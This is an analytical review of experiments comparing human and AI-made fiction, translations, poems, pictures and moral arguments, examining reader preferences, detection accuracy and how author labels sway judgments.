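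The 28 writers then acted as expert readers, though never of their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. In every comparison, readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, both unlabelled, and had to choose one. To judge quality, they picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI win rate | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI win rate |
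|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Expert, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Odds ratios above 1 favour the AI. They look more dramatic than the win rates because of how the researchers set up their model. Each comparison enters it twice, once for each passage, and the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If the AI's win rate is p, this gives

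odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)]²

which is the square of the ordinary odds. (The prompted figures average three models, so there the formula is only approximate.) Someone who took 0.13 for ordinary odds would conclude that human passages won 88 percent of the experts' quality comparisons. They won 73 percent.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI as 82.7 percent. This is probably the same result but counted by majority vote, since three experts judged each of the 150 pairs and 124 out of 150 is 82.7 percent.

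General readers slightly preferred the prompted passages for quality and experts clearly did not, however one counts. In their required written reasons, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and whether particular images worked. Experts agreed with each other moderately well on quality, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The general readers' kappa was only 0.08, so their 57 percent preference is a slight average lean among people with very different tastes.

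The general readers' verdict has some outside support. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

### Did the experts punish a source or a style?

Fine-tuning also made the passages harder for software to identify as AI-written. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage at the threshold the researchers chose. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the experts' preference reversed because fine-tuning removed detectable AI quirks.

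They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. It tests whether style, especially clichés, explains the link between Pangram's score, which goes from 0 to 1, and the experts' choices. Among the prompted pairs, moving from 0 to 1 on that score cut the odds that an expert preferred a passage for quality by a factor of about 7.5. To measure cliché density, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in every passage, two of the researchers removed the doubtful ones, and the remaining clichés were counted as a share of the passage's words.

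Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. Adding two other style features raised this to 25.4 percent, leaving about three quarters of the link unexplained. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning removed clichés, and experts seem to dislike them, but these percentages do not measure how much of the reversal came from removing them.

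The link between Pangram scores and experts' preferences is also not very informative. Pangram scored most human passages near 0 and most prompted AI passages near 1, so the score almost amounts to a label for the source. The finding that experts avoided high-scoring passages therefore largely repeats the finding that they preferred human ones. After fine-tuning, hardly any passages scored high, and the estimate of how often experts would choose one ranges from 37 to 89 percent. That range is too wide to show that a penalty for detectable text had disappeared.

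More importantly, a detector's score doesn't measure what readers believed. Chakrabarty and colleagues report no guesses from their readers about the source, so we don't know how many experts recognised the prompted passages as AI-written. Russell's experts had learned to spot AI text by working with AI, which an MFA does not require. Still, prejudice against AI could in principle produce the observed 27 percent win rate by itself. If experts recognised the AI passage in 46 percent of comparisons and always rejected it, and had no preference in the other 54 percent, the AI would win half of those, or 27 percent of the total.

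Several details suggest that the experts were responding to the prose instead, starting with their published reasons, which are about the writing. Three of them read GPT-4o's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, in which the weeks stretch out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two objected to that simile. They also disliked lines that explained what the passage had already made plain. None of the three mentioned a machine, though a reader who suspected one might have given the same reasons, and the researchers chose which examples to print. The reasons also depended on which passage the human one was paired with. One expert found the human passage "vulnerable and direct" next to GPT-4o's version, while another called it "very distant and expository" next to the fine-tuned version.

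The differences between models are harder to explain by prejudice. Experts preferred Claude's passages for quality 43 percent of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19 percent. The detector Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted passages, so Claude's were hardly less detectable than the others, at least to software. If experts had simply rejected anything machine-written, Claude should have done about as badly as the other models. Its style may have been less familiar to them, but the simpler explanation is that its prose was better.

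When choosing the better-written passage, the general readers slightly favoured text with high detector scores. Either they did not recognise the typical AI style or they did not mind it, and some may have liked it. The same features could therefore lower the AI's share of votes in one group and raise it in the other, even if no one thought about who the author was.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages from fine-tuned models. Many were shocked and said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, so they probably hadn't recognised those passages as AI-written when they chose them. The interviews don't show what the writers suspected about the passages from prompted models, where the penalty appeared.

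Random author labels could help show whether experts object to the prose itself or to its suspected source. New expert readers would compare the same prompted and human passages. Researchers would tell a third of them the true sources, another third that people wrote both passages, and the rest nothing. If the AI still won only about 27 percent of comparisons when readers believed that both authors were human, the experts would be objecting to the prose. If its share rose towards 50 percent, the suspected source would explain much of their preference for the human passages. Asking readers to guess who wrote each passage after they chose would show whether they believed what they were told. In *Know Your Author* (2026), author labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short fiction, though readers with writing degrees might react differently.

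### Newer models and longer reading

The models in that experiment are now old, and 450 words is a short sample of a writer's work. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task and did ask readers to guess which translation was the AI's. It used the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each opening about 8,000 words long in the published English translation. A system built from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 translated the same openings, checking and revising its own drafts. Fifteen keen readers of fiction each compared both versions of two books, without being told which was which.

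After reading the human and AI translations in full, readers wanted to continue with the human one in 19 of 30 cases, a lead that could be due to chance. A day later they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and had to choose one each time. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 percent), a statistically reliable result. Readers said the human versions sounded natural and drew them in. They also found the AI versions more uneven within a single book, which may be one reason why short excerpts make a model's writing look better than it is.

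The readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 cases. With so few cases, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent, but there is no sign that they were nearly always right, as Russell's experts were. Some were misled by familiar signs, treating em-dashes as proof of AI or assuming that an AI would not swear.

Readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human. For whole excerpts, this belief might be enough to explain the result. If every reader had chosen the version they believed to be human, the human translations would have won 17 of 30 cases, close to the actual 19. But readers stated their preference before making their final guess, so the preference may equally have come first.

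The passage-by-passage result is harder to explain by readers' beliefs about which translation was human. If readers had kept to their earlier guesses and always chosen the version they thought was human, they would have picked the human translation about 57 percent of the time, but they picked it 68 percent of the time. They may have revised their guesses once they saw the texts side by side, and Ferstler and colleagues did not ask for a new guess with each passage. But unless the guesses became considerably more accurate, part of the preference came from the wording itself.

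## Poems and pictures: people credit what they like to a human maker

Readers of the translated novels tended to prefer the version they believed a person had made, though they may have formed the preference before the belief. Researchers have found the same link for poems and pictures, with many more raters. In some of these studies, people liked the AI's work better on average but still gave higher ratings to work they believed was human.

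### Famous poets and their imitations

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known poetry experiments and published them in 2024 as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and avoided the poets' most famous poems. Then they asked ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each, regardless of quality.

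In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet, mixed with the five AI imitations of that poet, and judged who had written each one. They were right about 46 percent of the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, and called the imitations human more often than the originals. The five poems least often judged human were all by real poets, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, in Japanese and English). More people took T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI than any other poem. One reader complained that it didn't make sense or "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS".

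Davis (2024) points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that "indistinguishable" is too strong a word for this result. Davis, a computer scientist, went through all 100 poems and found that ChatGPT almost always wrote four-line stanzas with simple rhymes, even when imitating Whitman or Ginsberg. He proposes labeling a poem AI-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule classifies about 88 percent of the poems correctly. Davis wrote it after seeing the poems, and it misclassifies all five of Shakespeare's own sonnets, but the two groups clearly differed in a way that most readers missed or misread. About 90 percent of the readers read poetry a few times a year at most, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Davis expects that people would score very high after seeing five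 examples of each kind.

He also noticed that one of the 50 "AI" poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so it was reasonable to credit it to a person. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which must have made them harder for readers who were looking for something that made sense.

In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told a third of them that known poets had written the poems, told another third that an AI program had, and told the rest nothing. People told that an AI wrote the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities than people told that a human did, whoever the real author was. But the people told nothing rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. When asked how good each poem was, they gave the AI poems an average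 of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18, as Chen and colleagues calculate from the published data.

The gap is large, but it comes from only five poems of each kind, and the human poems were not by the five poets ChatGPT imitated. Davis adds that poets like Eliot and Plath weren't aiming for mass appeal, and that Longfellow or Kipling might have done better with these readers.

Porter and Machery argue that the AI poems were easier to understand, so readers who seldom read poetry enjoyed them more. These readers expected to prefer human poetry, so they took their enjoyment as a sign that a person had written the poem. They may also have mistaken the difficulty of human poems for machine-made nonsense. In the first experiment, people wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Davis thinks the point about ease is clearly right, and that it may be perfectly reasonable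 to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. If this explanation is correct, readers rated the AI poems higher because they were clear, not because they seemed human.

### The same pattern with newer models

Results from a newer model fit this account. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza for each. Each of 126 Czech speakers then saw one stanza per poem, either the poet's or the model's. They identified the source correctly 45.8 percent of the time. On a five-point scale starting at 0, they liked the AI stanzas more (2.0 against 1.4). They also liked stanzas they believed were human far more than those they believed were AI-made (2.3 against 1.0).

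Half the poems were modern free verse and half were nonsense verse. Readers rated the modern AI stanzas as making much more sense than the human ones (2.5 against 1.6), and they identified the source correctly only 40 percent of the time. With the nonsense verse, they rated the AI stanzas only slightly higher for sense (1.8 against 1.7), and accuracy was 51 percent. Porter and Machery's explanation predicts this pattern, although the two kinds of poem differ in other ways too. GPT-4.5 also added rhymes to free verse that had hardly any.

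People can credit what they like to a person even when the AI has no overall lead in the ratings. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) mixed prize-winning Japanese haiku with haiku from six models and gave them to 144 university students. Detection accuracy was 49 percent for GPT-5 and 50 percent for Gemini 2.5, but 67 percent for the much older LLaMA-2. The human and AI haiku received similar ratings. Oddi and colleagues then used the students' ratings of qualities such as fluency and overall liking to predict their verdicts. Given one haiku that a student had called human and one that a student had called AI-made, they could tell from the ratings which was which about 79 percent of the time. Using the ratings to predict whether a verdict was correct worked about as well as chance (50.5 percent, against 50 for chance).

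Only 24 students judged GPT-5's haiku, so that accuracy figure is rough. But it is consistent with *Creating a digital poet* (2026), in which 50 readers thought humans had written 54 percent of the poems by established poets and 52 percent of those by a digital poet named Naomi Efron.

### The AI Art Turing Test

The largest dataset comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which in 2024 posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by image generators. More than 11,000 readers judged which were which. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes how the organiser chose the pictures. The human ones were well-regarded works, from Renaissance paintings to digital illustration. The organiser left out AI pictures with garbled text or deformed hands, and human pictures that were too obviously human, such as those with readable text. Respondents therefore had to rely on subtle differences in style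 and quality, and their accuracy is weak evidence of how well people recognise ordinary AI images.

On average, raters identified the maker correctly 60.6 percent of the time. They judged 63 percent of the human pictures and 42 percent of the AI pictures to be human. The organiser had warned them about style, but it still misled them. They leaned heavily towards "human" for nineteenth-century styles and towards "AI" for digital art, although each style contained nearly equal numbers of both. They called every Impressionist picture human except the only one a person had painted, which was by Gauguin.

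After judging the pictures, respondents named a favourite. The two most popular pictures were both AI-made, but AI pictures were only slightly more popular overall. They made up 55.6 percent of favourites, compared with 52.2 percent of the other pictures the same people judged. Chen and colleagues found that, of the 9,152 respondents who named a favourite and judged its source, 76.6 percent said a human had made it. Other respondents said the same pictures were human-made 54.6 percent of the time.

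Part of such a gap could come from people who call nearly everything human, or from pictures that look human to nearly everyone. To remove both, Chen and colleagues fitted this equation to about 454,000 judgments:

JudgedHuman(i, j) = β × Favourite(i, j) + α(i) + γ(j) + ε(i, j)

Here i is a person and j a picture. JudgedHuman is 1 if the person said the picture was human-made and 0 if not, and Favourite is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite and 0 if not. The *fixed effects* are α and γ. Each person has their own α, which is higher for people who say "human" more often, and each picture has its own γ, which is higher for pictures that more people think are human-made. β is the extra chance of a "human" verdict when a picture is someone's favourite, beyond what we would expect from that person's habits and how human-made the picture looks to people in general. ε is whatever the other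 terms leave unexplained.

β came out at 22.1 percentage points, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way if we allow for variation between pictures. For example, 88 percent of those who chose the AI-made *Riverside Cafe* as their favourite called it human, against 67 percent of everyone else. The estimate was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). So people were about 21 points more accurate about their favourite than about other pictures if a person had made it, and about 21 points less accurate if an AI had. In signal detection terms, people said "human" more readily about their favourites, but they were barely better at telling the sources apart.

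Chen and colleagues tested whether the link between liking a picture and calling it human arises because people who love, for example, old paintings call all old paintings human. They compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, and the link was still 20.0 points. It was 22.6 points among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, so it does not depend on people recognising a famous painting they already loved. The link was also just as strong among people who mainly looked for errors, such as wrong numbers of fingers, as among people who said they judged good or creative art to be human.

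Liking a picture doesn't always make people think a person made it, though. Hardly anyone thought the AI-made *Ancient Gate* was human work, and even among the people who named it as their favourite, only 22 percent did.

### People who dislike AI art

Respondents also gave their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The last column of the table shows β, estimated separately for each group.

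| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | AI-made favourites believed human | Had an AI-made favourite and believed it human | Favourite link (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% | 24.8 points |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% | 24.7 points |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% | 22.4 points |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% | 21.0 points |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% | 16.6 points |

Many people who thought they hated AI art preferred it, as Astral Codex Ten put it, but most did not, since 53 percent of the most negative group chose a human-made picture. Those who chose an AI-made picture usually believed that a person had made it, so they weren't knowingly going against their own opinion.

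The most negative group often mistook its AI-made favourites for human work, partly because it chose pictures that other people also tended to misjudge. Other respondents called those pictures human 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the AI-made favourites of the most positive group. But when Chen and colleagues held the picture fixed, the most negative group was still about 9 points more likely to believe that an AI-made favourite was human.

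Yet this group was the most accurate over the whole test, at 63.9 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, professional artists who hated AI art averaged 68 percent. One artist, a friend of the organiser, picked out *Ancient Gate* as especially bad because its details had no logic, with ornaments that didn't look like anything and arches that trailed off halfway. Some people may dislike AI art because they notice such flaws, and others because they are tired of the repetitive AI images online, which the organiser had kept out of the test.

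### How AI poems can win while readers favour "human" ones

Blog readers who choose to take a test about AI art are an unusual group, and they named their favourite only after making all their guesses. Neither limitation applies to Porter and Machery's second experiment, where the 230 participants who saw no authorship labels rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of equation to these data. For a given reader and poem, each extra rating point went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing "human". The figure was nearly identical for AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4).

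Readers gave AI poems higher ratings, but they also gave higher ratings to poems they believed were human. Both results are possible because readers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They called 61 percent of the AI poems human, and only 55 percent of the human poems. The table below is a reconstruction from these shares and the average ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that poems judged human were rated 0.89 points higher overall than poems judged AI-made, and the table assumes this gap is the same for AI and human poems.

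| | Readers judged it human | Readers judged it AI-made | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poems | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Human poems | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| All poems | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Readers rated the AI poems higher than the human poems, both among poems they judged human and among poems they judged AI. They also rated poems they judged human higher than poems they judged AI, whoever the real author was. A researcher who looked only at readers' guesses would conclude that people prefer human poetry, while one who looked only at the real authors would conclude that people prefer AI poetry.

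The ratings also help explain why accuracy fell below 50 percent. If the 11.5-point slope also held between different poems, the AI poems, which were rated 1.12 points higher than the human poems, would have received about 13 percentage points more "human" verdicts. They received 6 points more. Either liking matters less when people compare one poem with another, or something about the AI poems made them slightly easier to recognize as AI.

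### Why liking and a "human" verdict go together

These results don't show which of the four explanations given earlier is right, but they give some support to the idea that belief raises enjoyment. People who read that known poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who read that an AI had. That is close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that readers who saw no label judged human and poems they judged AI-made, although naming a known poet could raise ratings by itself. If belief raises enjoyment, the link should also be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and in the picture test it was. However, some of those respondents may simply have chosen their favourite from the pictures they had already judged human.

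This explanation works less well for the people who liked AI art most, among whom the link was still 16.6 points. They may instead have taken their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. Chen and colleagues searched respondents' written explanations for words of praise such as "beautiful" or "soul". When an explanation contained such words, the respondent had judged the work human 80 percent of the time for pictures and 90 percent for poems, compared with 22 and 7 percent when it contained words such as "generic" and "soulless". But only 1.7 percent of the explanations for pictures, and 8.5 percent of those for poems, contained the words of praise, so either few people reason this way or few of those who do write it down.

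The consent page told the poem readers that the study was about perceptions of authorship in poetry, so although they gave their ratings first, that order does not establish that enjoying a poem led them to credit it to a human.

The equation also can't remove the effect of an impression that makes someone both like a picture and believe a human made it, because that impression is specific to one person looking at one picture. Recognising a famous work was the easiest such impression to test, and it does not explain the link between liking and belief. A sense that the artist meant something could still explain it, since AI pictures can give people that sense too.

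*Putting the Art in Artificial* (Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues, 2018), a small experiment that predates current image generators, tested whether the order of the questions matters. The 65 participants saw 60 images, half of them computer-generated. One group sorted all the images by source and then rated how attractive they were, and the other group rated them first. The researchers expected only the group that sorted first to prefer images they judged "man-made", because the other group would assume while rating that people had made everything. Both groups showed the preference about equally, and the real source had no reliable effect on ratings. This result doesn't rule out a wish to give consistent answers, which would link liking to perceived source whichever question came first.

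Chamberlain and colleagues suggest that people may have liked an image first and then assumed that a person made it. That is plausible for the group that rated first, if they suspected nothing. But an impression that affected both answers would produce the same result. A wish to be consistent seems a less likely explanation, because people would have had to remember their answers to 60 images. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of order.

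Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether people take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence of a human maker or enjoy it more because they already believe a human made it. It builds on an older finding that people in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could likewise increase people's enjoyment of a picture with something unrelated, such as pleasant music, and remind half of them about it. The reminder should weaken the link between enjoyment and belief in a human maker if people use enjoyment as evidence, but have little effect if the belief comes first.

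### When good work suggests a machine

People sometimes conclude the opposite, that work is too good to be human. In the picture test, when people explained a verdict with phrases like "too perfect" or "too clean", the verdict was "human" only 28 percent of the time. Another 477 respondents said their main strategy was to treat technically impressive art as AI-made. Even they called their favourites human 17.1 points more often than other pictures.

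Moral reasoning may be a clearer case. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, also an old model by now, wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from a class of 68 philosophy students. At first the participants didn't know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed it when asked who had written the passages.

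For each pair, participants chose the better passage on ten qualities or said they had no preference, which counted as zero. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of the ten, including intelligence, trustworthiness and fairness. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. Participants were right about 71 percent of the time on average, well above chance, although pairs are easier to judge than single items. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the chatbot by the quality of its reasoning.

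They also mention other clues, including length and word choice. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the human ones. 70 percent of participants said they noticed a difference in length, and as many mentioned word choice. If quality had been the main clue, participants should have identified GPT-4 most easily where they preferred it most. Its lead in quality was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of custom, but participants identified it slightly less often for the harmful acts (70 percent against 73).

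In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's moral dilemmas, participants agreed more with justifications they believed people had written, so even on moral questions, good reasoning doesn't always lead people to suspect a machine. What people think machines are good at may matter more. GPT-4 had its largest leads in seeming intelligent and rational, and no lead in compassion. When participants explained how they had spotted the computer, 68 percent said at least once that its answer was more rational or less emotional.

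## The same text under a different author label

Raters may guess who made a work based on how much they liked it. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the author label each rater sees before anyone reads the work.

The fullest version of such an experiment has three groups of raters, who see no labels, true labels, or swapped labels that credit the human text to an AI and the AI text to a person. Raters who learn that an AI wrote a text might score it lower because they look harder for the faults that AI writing really has and find them, which would make their scores more accurate. The swapped labels test this explanation. Labeling a human text as AI-made doesn't add those faults, so if the text also loses votes, the explanation fails.

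### Pairs of texts with true and swapped labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran all three conditions on three everyday writing tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between a human text and an AI text in each task. In the first task, they chose the more readable introduction to a Wikipedia article, either the original or a version that an AI had reworded for readability. In the second, they chose the clearer and more relevant summary of a news story. In the third, they chose the persuasive paragraph that better supported its argument, for example that social media should verify users' identities. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama 3.1 model, all of which are now old.

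In every condition, three workers judged each of 600 pairs. Each worker had to choose one text, which won a point. The *preference score* of the human texts is the average number of points they won per pair, so it runs from 0 to 3, and 1.5 is an even split. Dividing the score by three gives the win rate. The table shows the human texts' win rates and how often the workers who saw no labels guessed the author correctly.

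| Task | Correct guesses | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 50% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 57% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 50% | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a preference of over 30 percent for text labelled "Human Generated", is a relative increase. For rephrasing, true labels raised the human texts' score from 1.46 to 1.94, which is about 33 percent more but only 16 percentage points of win rate. After the swap, the human texts won less than a third of the comparisons. The model they were compared with hardly mattered, since human introductions with swapped labels won 31 percent of the time against both GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama.

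If the text and the labels each add a fixed amount to the win rate, simple arithmetic separates the two. Let T be the human texts' win rate under true labels and S their win rate under swapped labels:

text alone = (T + S)/2

pull of the labels = (T − S)/2

Judged on the text alone, the human-written summaries would win 42.2 percent of the time, about 8 points below an even split. The labels shifted that rate by 18.7 points up or down, depending on which text was labeled as human. In the other two tasks, the texts moved the rate about 2 points from an even split, and the labels moved it 16 or 17.

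The unlabelled results can be predicted from the same figures, assuming that a worker's guess about the author has as much effect as a label. Workers guessed the author of the summaries correctly 57 percent of the time and wrongly 43 percent, a margin of 14 points. The human summaries should therefore gain 0.14 × 18.7, or 2.6 points, and win just under 45 percent of the unlabelled comparisons. They won 45.0 percent. On the other two tasks, workers guessed no better than chance, so their guesses should not have changed the results, and the unlabelled results were within about a point of the text-alone figures. The close match on summaries may be luck, but guesses about the author clearly had almost no effect on the unlabelled comparisons, even though labels had a large effect.

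For the summaries, 57 percent of the workers' 1,800 guesses about authorship were correct, which is too many to put down to chance, so Zhu and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that workers could not tell the texts apart. The workers without labels also had to guess the author before choosing, so all of the workers were thinking about authorship. The typical worker took about four minutes to read a news article and two summaries and decide, and a label is a quick way to choose for someone in a hurry. The researchers instead suspect "human ego", an unwillingness to give up creative superiority, but they did not test this.

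In *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin found a smaller effect with more playful material. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 versions in English translation, including a sonnet and one in Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style.

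People chose the AI passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with true labels and 61.5 percent with swapped ones. Haverals and Martin define attribution bias as the last figure minus the middle one, which gives 13.7 points. They also express it as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two shares:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The formula gives more weight to a difference of a few percentage points near 0 or 100 percent than to the same difference in the middle of the scale. Here h is 0.28; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The same calculation gives about 0.68 for the workers who compared rephrased introductions.

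Some of the 13.7 points may be due to Queneau's name. The human label was "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", and the AI label named GPT-4. A reader who has never heard of Queneau may still suppose that a published and translated author knows how to write a sonnet. Haverals and Martin saw this problem and repeated the test with plainer labels, but only on AI models, so we don't know how a bare "human" label would affect their human raters.

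They also found that the labels could reverse a rater's criteria, so that the same feature counted for a passage under one author and against it under the other. As a hypothetical example, a rater might read a flat, repetitive sentence as a deliberate joke if it was labelled Queneau, but as a limitation of the model if it was labelled GPT-4. That isn't obviously a mistake in literature, because a joke depends partly on someone having meant it. But the raters were only judging which passage fitted the style, and that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

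### Answers and stories rated one at a time

When raters choose between a text labelled "human" and one labelled "AI", we can't tell whether the "human" label helped one text or the "AI" label hurt the other. Having raters score one text at a time can separate these effects if some raters see no label.

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, showed participants popular questions, each with one answer written by a person or a language model. They told a random half of the participants the source of each answer. Participants preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference shrank significantly when they knew the source. Because all the labels were true, some of the change could have come from readers noticing real faults in the AI answers once they knew the source.

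An experiment with false author labels makes that explanation less likely for fiction. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published it in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories on similar themes, three written by people and three by ChatGPT, and the label naming the author was sometimes false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that stories labelled as human got better ratings whoever had written them, but that the AI stories still averaged 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for how engaging they were. AI stories labelled as human got the highest ratings.

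Press accounts differ on the size of the study, which The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) puts at nearly 2,000 people. The figures may differ because another 905 people took part in two guessing experiments, and because an earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, had 1,498 raters. The Star's statement that four in ten could identify the AI stories comes from one of the guessing experiments. In the other, 52 percent were right. Each guesser had read two stories on the same theme and had to pick the human one, so when 40 percent were right, most had chosen ChatGPT's story, much as readers of the imitated poets had done. Guessers did better if they knew more about AI, but not if they knew more about fiction.

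Every reader in the rating experiment saw either a human or an AI author label, so the same ratings could have come from readers marking up stories labeled as human-written or marking down stories labeled as AI-written.

### Arguments with a known flaw

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a clearer right answer than judging stories, and it included a group that saw no label. The researchers took reader comments on 48 news articles about fairly neutral subjects such as digital rights and traffic. For each article, they had one soundly reasoned comment and one with a common fallacy, and experts had checked the classification. One comment appealed to tradition, arguing that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Others generalised from a few cases or claimed that one small step would lead to disaster.

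Nahar and colleagues gave 505 participants in the United States a short introduction to fallacies. They then told each of four groups that all the comments came from one kind of source: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the source. Everyone rated 32 comments, half of them fallacious, for logical accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The sets rotated so that each article appeared sometimes with its sound comment and sometimes with its fallacious one. At the end, participants answered questions about how much they trusted the commenter and how competent and likable the commenter seemed.

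| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Trust | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 | 3.91 |

Every group scored the fallacious comments lower than the sound ones, so raters still noticed the fallacies to some extent. But the gap fell from 1.47 points without a label to 0.42 with the label "human". With that label, fallacious comments that other people had rated between "slightly" and "somewhat" logically accurate scored well above "somewhat".

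The AI label, by contrast, had almost no effect on scores. Fallacious comments scored 2.53 with it and 2.40 without any label, a difference that could be chance. So these raters did not penalise AI. They were more lenient towards people, but only when the reasoning was bad, since sound comments scored about the same under all five conditions. A general preference for human writing should have raised the scores of sound comments too, and at around 3.8 out of 5 they had room to rise.

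Nahar and colleagues think the human label made people check less carefully. Participants who saw either of the labels that put a human first took about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for everyone else. Another possible explanation is that people often treat a remark in conversation as shorthand for a fuller argument and supply the missing step themselves, and perhaps do this more readily for a person than for a machine. That would also raise the ratings of flawed comments without changing those of complete ones. The shorter times favour the first explanation, although the experiment did not test either one directly.

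Oddly, the unlabelled group behaved like the AI group. Most people would presumably assume that a person wrote a comment under a news story unless they heard otherwise, so the "human" label should have added no information. Perhaps readers no longer assumed this by January 2026, when the experiment ran. Or the sentence "All comments are written by a human" may have given readers an assurance that the unlabelled group lacked.

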